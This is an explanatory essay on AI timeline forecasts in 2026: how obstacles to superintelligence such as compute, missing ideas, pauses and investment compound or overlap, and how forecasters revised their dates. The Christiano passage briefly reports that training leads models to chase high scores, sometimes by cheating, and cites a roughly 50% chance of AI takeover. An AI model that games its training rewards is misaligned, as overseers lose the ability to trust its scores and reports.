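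Sanders and Allyn-Feuer knew of the problem and said that their figures already took it into account. Their formula is correct if the figures are. But Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the rule seldom adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. The 46 per cent for chips and power is a good test of whether they adjusted enough, because it applies to a world that already has cheap robots and AGI able to do a person's work for under $25 an hour. Investors in that world would pay very high prices for more chips. The best defence of the figure is that money can't build factories quickly, since TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new generation of chips to full production.

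Small errors in estimating each step also compound. If the true chance of each of ten steps is 90 per cent, the chance of completing all ten is 35 per cent. A cautious forecaster who estimates 80 per cent for each step gets 11 per cent.

Some steps are also optional. If a step has a 40 per cent chance of success, and another route offers an independent 50 per cent chance of getting round it, the chance of getting past is 70 per cent. A strong result in one area can also make up for a weak one elsewhere. Suppose superintelligence needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Developers could get there with a tenfold gain from chips and a hundredfold gain from algorithms, but a forecaster who required a 32-fold gain from each would count the chip gain as a failure.

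### Which constraint binds, and when

The other method works with time instead of probability. Suppose a shortage of power would delay developers by one year, a missing idea by two and an international agreement by three. If each delay begins only when the previous one ends, the total is six years. If all three begin at once, the total is three years, because the two shorter delays end during the longest one.

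The two cases also differ in how much time removing an obstacle would save. If the delays run in sequence, ending the agreement early could save up to three years. If they run in parallel, it could save only one, because the missing idea would still delay developers until the end of the second year. Solving the power shortage would save no time in that case.

When AI makes researchers more productive, compute for experiments can become the next constraint, as Anthropic's experience with its own models shows. In spring 2026 the company asked its technical staff how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their productivity, and the 130 answers averaged about fourfold. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because researchers still needed large amounts of compute to test promising ideas. It thought a twofold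 speedup would take roughly ten times the productivity gain that staff had reported, or about fortyfold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was more optimistic, estimating that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

If, with compute fixed, the speed of progress rises as a constant power of staff productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.40. If staff became ten times as productive, progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.5 times as fast on Greenblatt's.

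### How the obstacles affect one another

The range from three to six years assumes that each obstacle holds developers up for a fixed time. Frictions, which slow progress without stopping it, can combine to cause more delay than the sum of their separate effects. With the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues assume, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.9 years. The table shows what happens if the growth of compute stops, if algorithms improve only twofold a year instead of threefold, or both:

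| Case | Time for a thousandfold increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 2.9 years | None |
| Algorithms slow | 3.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Compute stops growing | 6.3 years | 3.4 years |
| Both | 10.0 years | 7.1 years |

The separate delays add up to four years, but the obstacles cause a seven-year delay when they occur together. Slower progress in algorithms hardly matters while compute is growing fast, but once that growth stops, algorithms are the only remaining source of progress. The two slowdowns are also quite likely to happen together, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips that are in short supply.

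If investors held their spending steady instead of raising it every year, compute would grow only as fast as hardware improved, about 1.5-fold a year. The thousandfold increase would then take 4.6 years, even if algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

A deliberate pause might drive investors away. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment in AI runs on momentum and that a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", like the earlier long periods when funding for the field dried up. wolajacy opposes a pause and offers little evidence on how investors would react. AI companies also have much more income than in earlier slumps. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, and that its gross margin on running its models had risen from 38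 to over 70 per cent in a year. But Wiblin also estimates that the data centres the industry is building in 2026 would have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. A pause could therefore delay superintelligence for longer than it officially lasted if investors left, or for less time if chip factories kept running and developers caught up afterwards.

A delay caused by one obstacle also gives people time to overcome the others. If researchers have a 15 per cent chance each year of finding a missing idea, they have a 39 per cent chance of finding it within three years and a 73 per cent chance within eight. A long shortage of chips would therefore overlap with much of the wait for the idea. Governments would also have more time, which they might use to negotiate an agreement that added its own delay.

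AI could shorten several of these delays at once, since the same systems might search for ideas, design chips and write better tests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shortened the last part of his August forecast because he expected AI to speed up the design and manufacture of hardware. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought that, with this effect included, the gap between the automation of programming and AI as good as the best experts at nearly every intellectual task was quite unlikely to exceed five years. To allow for bottlenecks that nobody had thought of, Halstead made that stage last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, even when the calculation gave a shorter time.

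### Current forecasts

Forecasts changed a great deal in 2026, mostly towards earlier dates:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecasts | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2030 to 2035 (December 2025), about 2030 (May 2026) | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
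| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks | 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (November 2025) | With colleagues, 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 (November 2026) |

Lifland moved his forecast four years later over seven months in 2025, a shift larger than most estimates of the delay from any one obstacle. So anyone who adds a two-year delay to a forecast is adding it to a date that may already be wrong by several years.

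Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis is growing more confident partly because of progress with AI agents, and that he called today's agents practically a rehearsal for AGI. He has not said that the obstacles are gone. He also admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his dates may be partly meant to persuade.

The AI Futures Project is the most explicit about how its forecasts treat obstacles. Its simplest calculation, from August, estimates when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as productive, that the gain over normal productivity was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would require programmers to be 20 times as productive as normal. The gain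 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

The project's full model includes trends in compute, staff and the speedup from AI. It assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would make the dates a little later. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of the programming milestone arriving by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

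In November the project revised its dates because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would automate research so thoroughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team without AI, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect it in 2027.

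They published the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. Anthropic's redactions also make their biggest single source, METR's report, hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion, who wrote that it "is missing too much". thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half and thinks some forecasters are overreacting to news they should have expected. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's internal data also counts against such early dates.

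The forecasts also intentionally leave out political delays. The August dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Neither set accounts for the project's own proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, so a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to add a guess about politics.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, also expects developers to overcome the technical obstacles soon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts much faster progress within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon produce billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. He accepts that developers can't score AI systems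 reliably, and that training teaches models to pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating. But he sees this mainly as a danger and doesn't expect it to slow progress much. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

A large survey of AI researchers from late 2023 produced much later dates. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, a question that should have nearly the same answer, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had a worked-out forecast. The survey also predates the first reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how researchers see the obstacles now.

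### Earlier predictions of a halt

Predictions that progress would soon stall have a poor record, although many of them identified a real problem. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), Kannegieter argued against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI as soon as 2027. The paper argued that high-quality public text might run out around 2028, that language models couldn't reason, and that nobody knew how to stop them from inventing facts. Kannegieter thought each problem might be solvable, but only with new tools and more time.

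The warning about text was partly right. Developers did need more than additional human writing, and recent Claude models have improved a great deal with little change in how well their base models predict text. But running short of text did not stop progress, because developers switched to reinforcement learning and AI-generated data.

The claim about reasoning has held up less well. Kannegieter's evidence included ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. Less than five months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent using a large amount of computing power. The makers of ARC have since written harder puzzles, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower. The third objection still holds, because models continue to state falsehoods with confidence. In December 2026, the date Aschenbrenner forecast was still a year away.

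A year after Kannegieter's article, many people again expected a slowdown. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take a decade to make them work. The usual explanation was that agents needed continual learning or some other major change in design. Two months later Karpathy called the new coding agents a powerful "alien tool". As far as Wiblin could tell, researchers had made no progress on the supposed blockers. Models had simply become more reliable at each step of a task, and this kind of gradual improvement can look like the sudden removal of a barrier. An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right completes a 50-step task only 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it succeeds 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent of the time.

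Forecasts of rapid arrival have missed too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, showed AI transforming the world within about three years. When Kokotajlo later moved his own date back, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as proof that AGI was not coming in 2027 and never had been. But Kokotajlo soon moved his dates earlier again, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his forecast for the automation of programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, something that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months, so progress would be slower than the scenario but far from halted.

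The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is that AI fails every time at some tasks. Wiblin describes a METR rule of thumb that when a model succeeds half the time across a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Repeated attempts help with the middle group, but a company can't replace its human researchers while its models always fail at a third of such tasks.
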